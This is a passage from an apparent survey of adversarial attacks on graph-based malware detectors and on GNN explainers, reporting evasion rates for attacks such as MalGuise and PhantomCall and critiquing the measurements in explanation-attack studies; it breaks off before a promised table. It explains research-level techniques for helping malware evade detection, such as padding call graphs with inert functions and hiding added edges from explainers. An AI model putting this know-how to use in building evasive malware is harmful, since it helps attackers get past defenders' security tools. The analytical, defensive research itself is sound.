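At the 1% setting, when the attacker could see the probability, MalGuise evaded MalGraph for 97% of the malware and Magic for 99%. Returning only the verdict made almost no difference. In the comparison of system calls, which covered a sample of the evading files, 92% of those that had evaded MalGraph and 93% of those that had evaded Magic kept their behavior. An earlier attack that rearranges the whole file evaded MalGraph in only 16% of cases and Magic in 13%, and fewer than half of its files kept their behavior. Three common packing and disguise tools evaded the detectors in at most 3% of cases. MalGuise's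 edits were also small, with no more than four changed blocks in over 98% of the evading files.

Changing only the contents of the blocks, or only the links, worked against MalGraph and Magic in less than 5% of cases. Zhang and colleagues changed only the contents and always succeeded, but against different detectors. When Ling and colleagues ran that attack at the 1% setting, it evaded Magic in 25% of cases and MalGraph in 2%. At the 0.1% setting, the figures were 87% and 20%. Magic is built on DGCNN, as was one of the detectors Zhang and colleagues attacked, so even a perfect evasion rate against one detector may be a poor predictor of the rate against another of the same type.

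### Attacks on function call graphs

The earliest attacks on function call graphs focused on Android. *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023), for example, attacked three targets, including a graph convolutional network. *PhantomCall*, published in September 2026, extends these attacks to compiled Windows programs. Its black-box attack adds nodes and edges to the call graph by inserting functions that run but have no lasting effect.

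*PhantomCall*'s targets included the same trained version of MalGraph that Ling and colleagues had attacked. They also included SAFE+GNN, a GraphSAGE network that reads only the function call graph, in which each function has a numerical description of its code. The malware dated from 2025. The table gives the percentage of malware that the best version of the attack got past each detector at the two false-alarm settings.

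| Attack | MalGraph, 0.1% | MalGraph, 1% | SAFE+GNN, 0.1% | SAFE+GNN, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PhantomCall* | 96.8 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 85.0 |
| MalGuise | 91.1 | 82.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attack by Zhang and colleagues | 51.8 | 30.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

MalGuise is almost useless against SAFE+GNN because it changes blocks inside functions and adds no functions or calls. Without the added functions, the success rate of *PhantomCall*'s attack at the 0.1% setting fell from 97.4% to 0.9%. The attack also evaded MalConv, a detector that reads a file's raw bytes, in over 99% of cases, but MalGuise did nearly as well.

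*PhantomCall* attributes the success against GNNs to the pooling step, which treats added functions like original ones. The toy detector has the same weakness. Suppose an attacker adds nine blocks to the toy program, and these blocks call no system functions and have no links to the others. The encrypting block and everything around it are unchanged, and the block values still add up to 14. But the average falls from 14/6 to 14/15, or 0.93, and the probability of malware falls from above 0.9999 to 0.31.

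This dilution requires many additions when the detector averages over all functions. Files that evaded SAFE+GNN grew by a median of 5% at the 0.1% setting and 16.5% at the 1% setting. For MalGraph and MalConv, the added code was less than 0.5% of the typical file's size.

*PhantomCall* checks behavior with the test by Ling and colleagues, limited to malware that makes at least 20 system calls. Of the files that evaded detection, 90% to 93% passed for MalGraph and 94% to 97% passed for SAFE+GNN. Multiplying the evasion rate by the share that passed gives a rough estimate of how much malware both evades the detector and still works. At the 1% setting, the estimate is about 90% for MalGraph and 82% for SAFE+GNN.

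Retraining the detectors on examples of the attack reduced its success rate to 83% against MalGraph and 26% against SAFE+GNN. A rule based on traces of the attack flagged every edited file, but also 9.5% of harmless programs, far too many for a system that has to keep false alarms near 1%.

In the same experiment, the attack by Zhang and colleagues evaded MalGraph in 30% of cases, compared with 2% when Ling and colleagues tested it at the same setting on the same trained network. The malware was different, and *PhantomCall* used a reimplementation of the attack because the original researchers didn't respond to requests. MalGuise's evasion rate fell from 97% in Ling and colleagues' test to 82% in *PhantomCall*. One attack's measured lead over another can therefore depend heavily on who runs the test and which malware they use.

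### Attacks guided by explanations

The attacks described so far use the detector's verdict or probability to decide what to change. Others use an explainer, whose list of important features can show the attacker what to change.

*Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (2020) describes an attacker who can't see inside the detector and so trains a substitute. The attacker uses an explainer to find the substitute's most important features, then changes these in the malware. This works only if the real detector relies on similar features. Consistent with this, Zhu, Guo and Nepal (2021) found in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* that whether malware edited to evade one detector also evaded another depended on how far the two detectors' most important features overlapped. *Explanation-Guided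 Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) instead uses explanations after an attack. It compares the features the attack changed with an explanation of the verdict to find out whether the changes were responsible.

*Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs* (Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta, April 2026) applies the idea to a detector that combines a graph with a language model. The detector extracts a graph of the calls in a Windows program, follows it to produce a sequence of 16 function names, and classifies the sequence with the language model RoBERTa. The detector was about 95% accurate. The white-box attack scores each name with Integrated Gradients, replaces those that count as evidence of malware with made-up names, and repeats this if the verdict stays the same.

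Wheeler and colleagues report a success rate close to 100% on a dataset of about 9,600 programs and 94% on one of about 148,000. These figures exclude programs in which no name counted as evidence of malware, because the attack had nothing to replace in them. The table gives the range of average success rates across different numbers of repetitions, with 2,500 malicious programs in each trial.

| Dataset | Programs with something to replace | All programs |
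|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 94–99.7% | 88–91% |
| Larger | 85–97% | 62–70% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to what a real attacker could achieve against this detector, as Wheeler and colleagues suggest. It still describes a feature-space attack, in which they edited the sequence of names without building a program. They suggest that an attacker could get the same sequence by moving functions to external files, but concede that moving many functions could break the program.

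These attacks also test the explanations, much as Fidelity+ does, but they replace the parts an explanation identifies instead of deleting them. If changing those parts reverses the classifier's decision, the explanation contained information about what the classifier used on the unedited program.

Testing this conclusion requires a comparison with randomly chosen changes. If replacing any few names reversed the verdict, the explanation would have contributed nothing. Wheeler and colleagues don't make this comparison, and it matters more here because their attack replaces every name that has a positive score, which could be most of the 16. The model might also misclassify the altered programs simply because the made-up names weren't in its training data. Deletion causes the same problem in graphs.

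Even with a proper comparison, the conclusion would apply only to the program before the edit. The edit changes the explainer's input, so an explainer that succeeded on the original program may not point to the edit or to the malicious code in the changed one. The attacks described here are designed to change only the detector's verdict, but others are also designed to mislead the explainer.

An explanation can be correct even if an attack guided by it fails, because evidence elsewhere in the program can preserve the verdict, as it does in the toy program.

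### Evenly spread explanations and robustness

If a detector relies on a few features, an attacker has to change only those few. Its explanations should then concentrate on the same features, while those of a more robust detector should be more evenly spread. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested this idea on five classifiers that use Drebin's features. One of their two measures of evenness is

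$$\mathcal{E}_2(r) = \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|}$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of feature $i$ and $m$ is the number of features considered. Four features with a relevance of 1 each give an evenness of 1. If one of them has a relevance of 7 and the other three still have 1, the evenness is 10/(4 × 7), or 0.36.

Melis and colleagues ran white-box attacks in feature space on 1,000 malicious apps, adding features but never removing any. The attacks were sparse, meaning they changed few of the available features. Classifiers with more even explanations held up better. For one app from the Plankton family, the attacker had to add at least 31 features to evade a standard classifier, which had an evenness of 0.26, and at least 39 to evade SecSVM, which had an evenness of 0.53.

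The relationship held for explanations from Integrated Gradients and from a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but not reliably for plain gradients. One likely reason is that plain gradients can assign relevance to features the app doesn't have, whereas the multiplication sets the relevance of those features to zero.

Evenness is more useful for comparing classifiers on the same app than for comparing apps. Under SecSVM, another app had a higher evenness, 0.66, but the attacker needed to add only 31 features. Five classifiers are also a small sample, and SecSVM may account for much of the correlation because its designers limited its weights to spread them out.

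Spreading the weights forces an attacker to change more features but doesn't prevent the attack. DroidBreaker evaded Drebin and SecSVM with every app, changing an average of 1.0 features for Drebin and 6.2 for SecSVM. Both averages are far lower than the numbers for the Plankton app, perhaps because DroidBreaker can also hide features that the malware already has.

The same evenness gives analysts more to read, because when a detector spreads its decision over hundreds of features, a complete explanation can't be short.

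An explanation can also spread importance evenly across features because the explainer is poor, as with LEMNA in the tests by Warnecke and colleagues. Evenness is therefore evidence about a detector only if the explainer is faithful to that detector. Melis and colleagues tested no graph-based detectors, and it is still unknown whether the link between evenness and robustness holds for GNNs, where one added edge can affect many nodes at once.

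### Old malware, static detectors and few targets

Much of this evidence comes from old malware. Melis and colleagues studied apps from 2010 to 2012 and from 2014 to 2016, and the newest test apps used by Scano and colleagues are from 2022. *PhantomCall* used malware from 2025, but it attacked a version of MalGraph trained on an older collection. Detectors become less accurate as malware changes, so an attack on such a model may succeed partly because its training data is old.

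The graph-based detectors in these experiments are also static. Ling and colleagues note that MalGuise leaves the program's execution unchanged, so it wouldn't affect a detector that watches what the program does. But *Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack on detectors that read the sequence of system calls a program makes while running. The attack adds calls to the sequence, and 89% of the modified programs kept their original function when run in an isolated machine.

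The range of targets is also narrow. Both main experiments with working Windows files include MalGraph as a target, and *PhantomCall*'s attack succeeds partly because of MalGraph's pooling step. *PhantomCall* suggests that networks that give more weight to relevant functions might resist attacks better, but it didn't test any. It also excluded packed files and detectors that build their call graphs from calls to outside functions.

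Commercial products are also hard to assess, because they combine several methods and their makers don't publish the details. Ling and colleagues tried MalGuise on five antivirus products. The attack's success rate was 11% against the most resistant product and 75% against the least, compared with 97% or more against the two graph-based research detectors.

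## Can a few changed edges alter the explanation and leave the verdict alone?

MalGuise and the attack in *PhantomCall* try only to change the verdict. An explanation attack keeps the malware verdict but misleads the analyst about the reason for it. Two studies from 2024 tested how easily this kind of attack works on GNNs, using molecules, online discussions, shopping data and artificial networks, but no malware. Neither study checked whether an edited graph could exist in the real world.

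### The attacker's problem

In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues write the attack as an optimization problem. Let $E_S$ be the edges that the explainer marks in the original graph and $\tilde{E}_S$ the edges it marks after the edit. The attacker wants to displace as large a share of the original explanation as possible:

$$\max \frac{|E_S \setminus \tilde{E}_S|}{|E_S|}$$

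The edit has to satisfy four constraints:

1. Every edge in $E_S$ stays in the graph. Otherwise the attacker could simply delete the explanation.
2. The number of added and deleted edges stays within the perturbation budget.
3. The number of links per node keeps nearly the same distribution as before.
4. The classifier gives the same verdict.

The constraint on $E_S$ makes the problem relevant to malware. In the toy program, it would forbid cutting the link between B2 and B3, so the path to the encrypting block would remain for the explainer to mark. The constraint on links per node suits programs less well. It compares the two graphs by fitting a power law, a pattern typical of social networks, where a few people have very many contacts. A basic block usually has one or two outgoing jumps, and the test doesn't check whether a new jump makes sense in a program.

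Li, Pang and colleagues assume a gray-box attacker, who knows the explainer's loss function and the edges it marked, but not the mask values or the explainer's internal settings. In practice, the attacker needs more than this, because computing the loss requires running the classifier on altered graphs, and the attacker chooses the final edit by comparing the explainer's outputs. A malware author would therefore need a copy of the detector, or a good substitute, and some way to query the explainer. Li, Pang and colleagues have in mind explainers offered as an online service. An explainer that runs only inside a security team's network would be much harder to reach.

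They also prove that finding the best edit is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly for every large graph. Their two attacks only approximate the best edit, so a better approximation might do more damage than they measured.

### Chosen edits against random ones

Li, Pang and colleagues trained a graph convolutional network on six datasets, reaching accuracies between 81% and 93%, and tested only cases that it classified correctly. BA House, BA Community and Tree Cycle are artificial graphs with planted patterns. OGBN-Products links Amazon products that customers buy together. In these four datasets, the network classifies single nodes. In MUTAG and in Reddit-Binary, a set of discussion threads, it classifies whole graphs, as a malware detector does.

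The explainers were GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and the self-explainable network GSAT. The table shows the percentage of explanatory edges displaced by random edits and by the stronger of the two attacks, both with the same budget.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer: random | GNNExplainer: attack | PGExplainer: random | PGExplainer: attack | GSAT: random | GSAT: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA House | 5 | 20 | 17 | 42 | 34 | 51 |
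| BA Community | 17 | 30 | 11 | 25 | 14 | 46 |
| Tree Cycle | 23 | 64 | 5 | 48 | 9 | 48 |
| OGBN-Products | 21 | 42 | 8 | 36 | 12 | 32 |
| MUTAG | 35 | 65 | 45 | 65 | 26 | 70 |
| Reddit-Binary | 33 | 48 | 30 | 43 | 27 | 57 |

The attack displaced more edges than random edits did in all 18 combinations, averaging 46% against 21%. This is good evidence that an attacker who chooses edits carefully can do more harm than random edits do. But the 70% that Li, Pang and colleagues highlight is the highest of the 18 results, and the samples are small, with 40 graphs each for MUTAG and Reddit-Binary.

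On MUTAG, two random changes displaced 35% of GNNExplainer's explanation and 45% of PGExplainer's, more than half of the attack's apparent effect there. Some of this displacement may occur without any edit, since Di Mauro and colleagues found that restarting GNNExplainer on an unchanged graph often gave a very different ranking. Li, Pang and colleagues used random edits and one other simple attack as baselines, but not a second run on the unedited graph, which would have shown how much of the 35% came from variation between runs.

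The attacker's budget also affects how to interpret a displaced edge. On Reddit-Binary, the explanation has ten edges and the attacker may change two, yet the attack displaced almost five. Added edges could have replaced at most two of those, so the explainer must also have reranked edges the attacker never touched. On OGBN-Products, the explanation has 25 edges, the attacker may change ten, and the attack displaced between ten and eleven. Added edges entering the explanation could account for nearly all of that displacement. Such an explanation would help a defender by revealing the attacker's edits, but under the overlap score it counts as a success for the attack.

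Li, Pang and colleagues examined individual explanations from PGExplainer and found that the attack sometimes replaced one connected piece of the graph with a quite different connected piece, and sometimes broke the explanation into scattered edges. A different connected piece would probably mislead an analyst more, because scattered edges look odd. The attack also displaced a larger share of short explanations than of long ones, which is unfortunate because analysts need short ones.

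The edits are hard to notice even when the edited graph is compared with the original. Every graph edited by the stronger attack scored above 0.95 against its original on two measures of structural similarity. A security team that receives new malware also has no original to compare it with.

The stronger attack took about four seconds per molecule on a laptop. But its running time can grow with the square of the number of nodes, because an edge could connect any pair of them. An average call graph with 27,000 functions has about 364 million pairs, so the attack may be much slower on real programs unless the attacker restricts the search.

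### When the attacker doesn't know the explainer

A malware author may not know which explainer the analysts use. To test this case, Li, Pang and colleagues took the graphs they had edited against mask-based explainers and gave them to four explainers of other types. SA uses plain gradients. CAM splits the classifier's output among the nodes. GraphSVX fits a simple model that approximates Shapley values, and GEM trains a separate network to generate explanations. The results for MUTAG were:

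| Explainer | Displaced by random edits | Displaced by the transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| SA | 18% | 54% |
| GEM | 11% | 40% |
| CAM | 18% | 38% |
| GraphSVX | 15% | 35% |

Across all six datasets, the transferred attack displaced 25% to 55% of the edges and always did better than random edits. Keeping the choice of explainer secret therefore gives only limited protection.

The result for SA is the most informative because SA uses plain gradients, which involve no random choices, so restarts can't account for any of the change. SA also has no mask for an attacker to manipulate. If an edit that targets one explainer's loss also changes the classifier's gradients, it has probably changed how the classifier processes the graph. An explanation that changes for this reason may still be faithful, as in the example of the detector that switched from part A to part B.

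The attack is much weaker when the attacker doesn't know the explainer's loss and has to use a substitute. On MUTAG, it displaced 42.5% of GNNExplainer's edges instead of 64.8%, while random edits displaced 34.6%. Averaged over all 18 combinations, the share displaced fell from 46% to 35%. For PGExplainer on MUTAG, the attack displaced 49%, four points more than random edits but less than the other simple baseline's 56%. That baseline requires the explainer's mask values, which this attacker doesn't have. Li, Pang and colleagues write that the weaker attack still outperforms both baselines, but it does so in 16 of the 18 combinations.

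They call this test black-box, but the attacker still has to run the classifier on altered graphs. The substitute loss is also close to GNNExplainer's, with the same prediction loss and the same penalty on mask size, and lacks only the entropy term. An attacker who guesses the loss less accurately might do no better than chance.

### An attack with full knowledge

Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) tested the worst case for the defender in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*. In their white-box attack, GXAttack, the attacker knows the graph, its labels, the classifier and the explainer. They targeted PGExplainer partly because an earlier comparison had found its explanations the least unstable. The classifier is a two-layer graph convolutional network that labels individual nodes.

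The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\hat{G}} \; \sum_{c} P(c \mid G)\,\ln P(c \mid \hat{G}) \;+\; \beta\,\big(1 - \cos(M, \hat{M})\big)$$

Here $P(c \mid G)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class $c$ on the original graph, and $\hat{G}$ is the edited graph. The sum is largest when the probabilities don't change. $M$ and $\hat{M}$ are the explainer's edge scores before and after the edit. The cosine of two identical sets of scores is 1, so the second part grows as the explanation moves away from the original. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two parts, and a budget limits how many edges the attacker may flip (add if absent, delete if present). Li, Pang and colleagues require the original explanatory edges to stay in the graph, but Li, Geisler and colleagues don't.

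The experiments used seven artificial networks with known planted patterns that determine each node's label. Explanation accuracy is the number of edges that the explanation and the pattern share, divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. If the pattern has six edges and the explainer marks five, of which four are correct, the accuracy is 4/7, or 0.57.

Of the datasets tested, GXAttack did the most damage on a network of about 299 nodes and 970 edges. PGExplainer's accuracy there was 0.641 before any edits. The table shows the results of GXAttack and of two kinds of random edit, averaged over five trials.

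| Edit | Edges changed | Accuracy afterwards | Nodes with a new label | Average change in probability | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GXAttack | 5.6 | 0.375 | 0.2% | 0.140 | 0.975 |
| Random flips anywhere in the network | 15 | 0.638 | 1.1% | 0.009 | 0.945 |
| Random rewiring near the node | 16 | 0.045 | 19.9% | 0.210 | 0.941 |

Across seven datasets, GXAttack flipped an average of 3.3 to 7.0 edges and lowered explanation accuracy by 0.09 to 0.27, while the predicted labels hardly changed. On the dataset with the largest drop, a longer search increased the drop from 0.269 to 0.364, so these figures understate what the attack can do.

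Li, Geisler and colleagues found that explanation accuracy can fall sharply when a handful of edges are flipped, and they conclude that explanations from common GNN explainers can't be trusted. But several details in their results make it unclear how much of the fall is due to the explainer and whether an optimized attack was needed to produce it.

### What the fall in accuracy means

The gap between 0.375 and 0.638 may partly reflect how few random flips can affect the result, not just how well the edges were chosen. A two-layer network uses only nodes up to two links away from the one it classifies. With 299 nodes, a random flip could hit any of 44,551 pairs, and few of them are close enough to matter. The probabilities barely moved after the random flips, which fits this explanation.

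Random rewiring near the node is a more relevant comparison, and it damaged the explanations far more than GXAttack did. Li, Geisler and colleagues set this result aside because rewiring changed the labels of a fifth of the nodes. But explanation accuracy averaged 0.045 across all nodes, so it can't have averaged more than about 0.056 across the four fifths that kept their labels. An attacker could therefore rewire edges near a node at random, discard the attempts that change the label, and damage the explanations more than GXAttack does. Rewiring used nearly three times as many changes, so it is unclear which attack is stronger when both make the same number.

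The tests on other explainers raise a different doubt. Li, Geisler and colleagues gave the edited graphs to explainers that GXAttack hadn't targeted and to a control that marks edges at random. These results come from a single run on the same dataset, so the figures for PGExplainer differ slightly from those above. GNN-LRP applies LRP to graphs.

| Explainer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share lost |
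|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.648 | 0.347 | 46% |
| GNN-LRP | 0.713 | 0.394 | 45% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.711 | 0.397 | 44% |
| GradCAM | 0.708 | 0.397 | 44% |
| SubgraphX | 0.532 | 0.375 | 30% |
| Random marks | 0.170 | 0.096 | 44% |

The control explainer ignores the classifier, so the attack cannot mislead it, and its loss must come from the way the test measures accuracy. The lower scores therefore do not by themselves show that the attack transfers well. One likely cause of the control's loss is that an explanation always contains the top quarter of the edges. Suppose a node's neighbourhood has 20 edges, six of which form the pattern. The explainer marks five edges, and if all five are correct, the accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83. If added edges connect the node to new regions and the neighbourhood grows to 40 edges, the explainer has to mark ten. Even if these include all six correct edges,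 the accuracy is only 6/10, a drop of more than a quarter without any mistake in ranking the edges. Deleting pattern edges could lower the scores too.

On the other five datasets in this test, the control lost between 21% and 35% of its score and PGExplainer lost between 30% and 37%. A good explainer and a random one could lose the same proportion for different reasons, so we can't tell from these figures how much of PGExplainer's loss is real. They do show that the raw fall from 0.641 to 0.375 overstates the damage to the explainer.

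The cosine similarity supports the same conclusion. Li, Geisler and colleagues compute it after setting the top quarter of the edge scores to 1 and the rest to 0, so a similarity of 0.975 means that only about one marked edge in 40 differs. Replacing so few edges could lower the accuracy from 0.641 to about 0.60, but not to 0.375. Either the two measures cover different sets of edges, such as the whole network and the node's neighbourhood, or much of the fall comes from how the accuracy is counted. Random flips reduced the similarity more than the attack did, yet left the accuracy almost unchanged. Li, Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures needn't be related, and give this as a reason for not testing real data, where the correct explanation is unknown.

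This is awkward for an attack whose objective uses cosine similarity to measure the change in the explanation. They also report that varying $\beta$ from one millionth to ten hardly affected the results. If the term that targets the explanation can shrink to almost nothing without weakening the attack, its contribution is unclear.

GXAttack keeps the labels but changes the probabilities by an average of 0.14, which is 15 times the effect of the random flips. A change of that size could take a node from 95% confidence to 81%. Because Kiourti and colleagues also require similar raw scores, their stability test would probably exclude many of these edits. The attack did the least harm to explanations of nodes that the classifier labeled with at least 90% confidence, where the probabilities also moved least. Those explanations were less accurate to begin with, so they had less accuracy to lose.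 The attack by Li, Pang and colleagues has an even looser constraint, requiring only that the label stay the same.

Accuracy also depends on the assumption that the classifier uses the planted pattern. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that planted patterns reflect human reasoning, while a network may rely on a variant of the pattern or on something that merely accompanies it. In that case, an explanation that loses accuracy becomes less plausible but not necessarily less faithful. Li, Geisler and colleagues reduced this risk by using a data generator designed to avoid redundant and trivial explanations, but two of their findings still give reason for caution. Explanations were no less accurate for misclassified nodes than for correctly classified ones. And before any attack, Integrated Gradients scored 0.134, below the random control's 0.170, although it was among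 the best explainers in tests on malware detectors. The method may have been poorly suited to this task, or the classifier may have relied on something other than the pattern.

Neither study reports whether the new explanations still support the verdict, which Fidelity− would measure. Li, Pang and colleagues count displaced edges, and Li, Geisler and colleagues compare explanations with the planted pattern or with each other. The evidence that explanations are unstable is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are unfaithful. An analyst who needs to find the encrypting block is worse off if the explanation has moved away from it, whether or not the new explanation is faithful.

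The graphs in both studies are also easier to explain than program graphs. Li, Geisler and colleagues left out larger networks because most explainers scored below 0.3 on them without any attack, which they considered too inaccurate to be worth attacking. Their largest network has about 1,018 nodes. If accuracy keeps falling as graphs grow, explanations of an average call graph may be inaccurate even without an attack.

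### Why masks shift so easily

As the toy program showed, a graph can contain more evidence than the verdict needs. A mask-based explainer then has several almost equally good answers, and a small edit can change which one ranks first.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, trace another form of instability to surplus evidence of this kind. When they trained the same self-explainable networks from different random starting points, they got different explanations. They attribute this to weak pressure on the networks to keep explanations short, which leaves room for unnecessary edges. They found the redundancy difficult to remove, but combining the explanations of several networks reduced its effects.

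A heavier penalty on long explanations isn't always better. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations*, Tai and colleagues gradually increased this penalty for the network SMGNN. The scores of important edges hardly depended on changes in the scores of neighbouring edges when the penalty was weak, but depended on them heavily when it was strongest. The network's accuracy also fell from at least 95% to 81% under the strongest penalty. An explainer limited to too few edges may drop some of the important ones.

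Keeping only the top $k$ edges adds to the problem, because it turns small differences in scores into large differences between explanations. If the tenth edge has a mask value of 0.51 and the eleventh 0.50, a change of 0.02 is enough to swap them, and a ten-edge explanation then shares only nine edges with the original.

Suppose an attacker adds a jump from B1 straight to B3 in the toy program. The average block value rises from 2.33 to 2.5, so the verdict stays the same. The new link also changes the divisors for B1 and B3, which changes how much their other links contribute.

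| Link | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|
| B2–B3 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| B1–B3 (added) | none | 2.25 |
| B1–B2 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| B3–B4 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| B1–B6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B5–B6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B2–B4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B4–B5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The original explanation for $k = 3$ was B2–B3, B1–B2 and B3–B4. After the edit, B2–B3 and the added link come first, and B1–B2 and B3–B4 tie for third place. Their mask values are also equal, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Either way, the edit displaces a third of the explanation, about as much as random edits did for GNNExplainer on MUTAG. But at least two of the three marked links still lead to the encrypting block, so the analyst would find the encryption just as easily as before.

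*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* makes the same criticism of tests on image classifiers. Counting the overlap between the top $k$ pixels penalizes even a reasonable shift to neighbouring pixels, so random changes to an image can look like a strong attack. On graphs, a score that gave partial credit for nearby edges would probably reduce the measured effect of random edits, and perhaps of the attacks too. Li, Pang and colleagues don't report such a score.

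Mask-based explainers have a further disadvantage in such tests because the edges they select don't have to be connected. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) compares GNNExplainer and PGExplainer with methods that search only for connected subgraphs. The paper notes that disconnected selections agree with each other less, which lowers the measured stability of the mask-based methods. Its results therefore describe how these explainers behave when they must return a fixed number of edges, not how they rank in general.

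Near-ties and the cutoff can't explain all the changes in explanations. When Tai and colleagues fed explanations back into networks such as GSAT, important edges mostly kept their scores. In the attack by Li, Pang and colleagues, GSAT lost 70% of its explanatory edges on MUTAG, compared with 26% after random edits. The datasets differ, but a gap that large suggests that chosen edits can also displace edges that normally keep their scores.

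### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the two attacks. Later papers mostly cite the result as established; *ATEX-CF* (2026), for example, describes mask-based explainers as highly fragile. The main response, *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), came from the original group and presents a defence that guarantees consistent explanations up to a certain number of changed edges.

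More recent evidence suggests that explanations can be unstable even without an attacker. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained three types of GNN to distinguish kinds of random graph whose differences are known from theory. The networks classified the graphs perfectly, but the features that GNNExplainer ranked as important varied substantially with the type of network, its settings and the random seed, and often disagreed with the theory. Some of this variation may come from differences between the classifiers.

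## Can one edit fool the classifier and also stay out of the explanation?

The attacks by Li, Pang and colleagues and by Li, Geisler and colleagues change the explanation but keep the verdict. Changing the verdict too is harder, because if one added edge turns "malware" into "harmless", the new verdict depends heavily on that edge, and a faithful explainer should report it. Researchers have therefore hoped that explanations could expose tampering.

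### Explanations as a check for tampering

The idea of using explanations to detect attacks began with images. *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises* (Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues, 2017) proposed comparing an image's explanation with its classification, because an attack changes the classification but hardly changes what a person sees. *ML-LOO* (2019) detects attacks from attribution scores, including scores for the network's middle layers. Bhusal and colleagues rejected images whose attribution scores had an unusual spread.

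Such checks can be fragile. Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), a 2018 method, strengthens the neurons in a face recognizer that respond to features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and raises an alarm if the prediction changes. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) retested it. For one type of attack, AmI's developers had reported catching 97% of the altered images, but Ma and Ye caught only 19% with the default settings. They could match the published figures only by tuning one setting separately for most of the attacks. In another test, AmI caught all 1,320 altered images that had fooled the recognizer, but this meant little because it also flagged 92% of the 5,385 altered images that the recognizer had still identified correctly.

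Some evidence comes from malware detectors that read lists of features. Lu and Thing (2022), in *PhilaeX*, edited Android malware to evade a detector and checked whether explainers gave high scores to the added features. Their own explainer did so more often than LIME or SHAP. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, however, an average of 45% of the edited inputs across several malware and image classifiers had explanations that matched the edits only weakly, even though the attacks weren't designed to hide the edits. Part of the reason is that about 36% of the changes favored the original verdict. A faithful explanation of the wrong verdict should leave those changes out, so even a perfect explainer would reveal only the changes that helped fool the classifier.

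In *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on a two-layer graph convolutional network that sorted research papers into topics using the links between them. Nettack, a standard attack, added links to a paper until the classifier chose the wrong topic, and it succeeded about 95% of the time. GNNExplainer then ranked the links by their importance to the wrong classification, and the researchers checked whether the added links were among the top 15.

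The measure used to score each ranking is 1 if the added edges come first and 0 if none makes the list. Rankings for papers with few links scored about 0.4. If only one edge was added, that score puts it in fourth or fifth place, high enough for an analyst to notice. PGExplainer also revealed added edges.

In *GISExplainer*, Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024) treated the explanation as the damaged part of the graph and repaired it, which made the classifier more accurate on the attacked graphs. However, they attacked only ten target nodes and reported no comparison with repairing randomly chosen edges, which might also have improved accuracy.

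### Why the two goals conflict

Suppose a detector gives a program a 0.9 probability of being malware, and adding one edge lowers this to 0.2. The verdict is now "harmless", with a probability of 0.8. Removing the edge would lower that probability to 0.1, so the edge's Fidelity+ is 0.7. The more an added edge lowers the malware probability, the higher it should rank in the explanation.

GNNExplainer's mask also favors edges that support the current verdict, and the attacker added edges to support that verdict. But several masks can be almost equally good, as in the toy program, so an added edge can be decisive in the whole graph and still be missing from the set that the explainer finds.

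GEAttack, the method that Fan, Jin and colleagues propose, searches for edits of this kind. In general terms, it minimizes

$$-\ln P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{G}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{e \,\in\, \hat{G} \setminus G} M_e(\hat{G})$$

Here $G$ is the original graph, $\hat{G}$ is the edited one and $\hat{y}$ is the wrong verdict the attacker wants. The first term is small when the classifier is confident in that verdict. The second sums the explainer's mask values over the added edges only, so marking original edges adds no penalty. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the added edges counts relative to fooling the classifier.

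The second term is hard to compute because the mask is the result of an optimization, and each new edge changes it. GEAttack therefore solves two nested problems. In the inner one, it imitates the explainer on the current graph to predict which edges the explainer would mark, and a rough imitation was good enough. In the outer one, it uses that prediction to choose the next edge.

Fan, Jin and colleagues also varied how much weight the attack gave to hiding its added edges from the explanation. Increasing the weight at first made the edges harder to find, and the attack still succeeded every time. With more weight, the success rate on one dataset fell to 95%, and beyond a certain point the edges became no harder to find. Fooling the classifier and hiding the edges therefore conflict, but an attacker can do some hiding without making the attack less successful.

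### How many added edges the explainer still found

The main experiments used three networks of research papers. CiteSeer and Cora link papers by citation, while ACM links papers by the same author. The attacker had white-box knowledge of the classifier and the explainer, but could only add edges to the target paper, and at most as many as it already had. This is a generous budget, since a paper with four edges could end up with eight.

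GEAttack produced the intended wrong verdict every time on all three datasets. Nettack and FGA-T, a simpler gradient-based attack, succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases. These rates probably overstate how well the attacks work, because Fan, Jin and colleagues chose target papers that the classifier had already misclassified under a basic attack. Another baseline, which linked the target to random papers from the desired class, succeeded in only 54% to 64% of cases.

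The table gives the percentage of added edges that GNNExplainer ranked in its top 5 and top 15. The top-5 results come from the version published in 2023.

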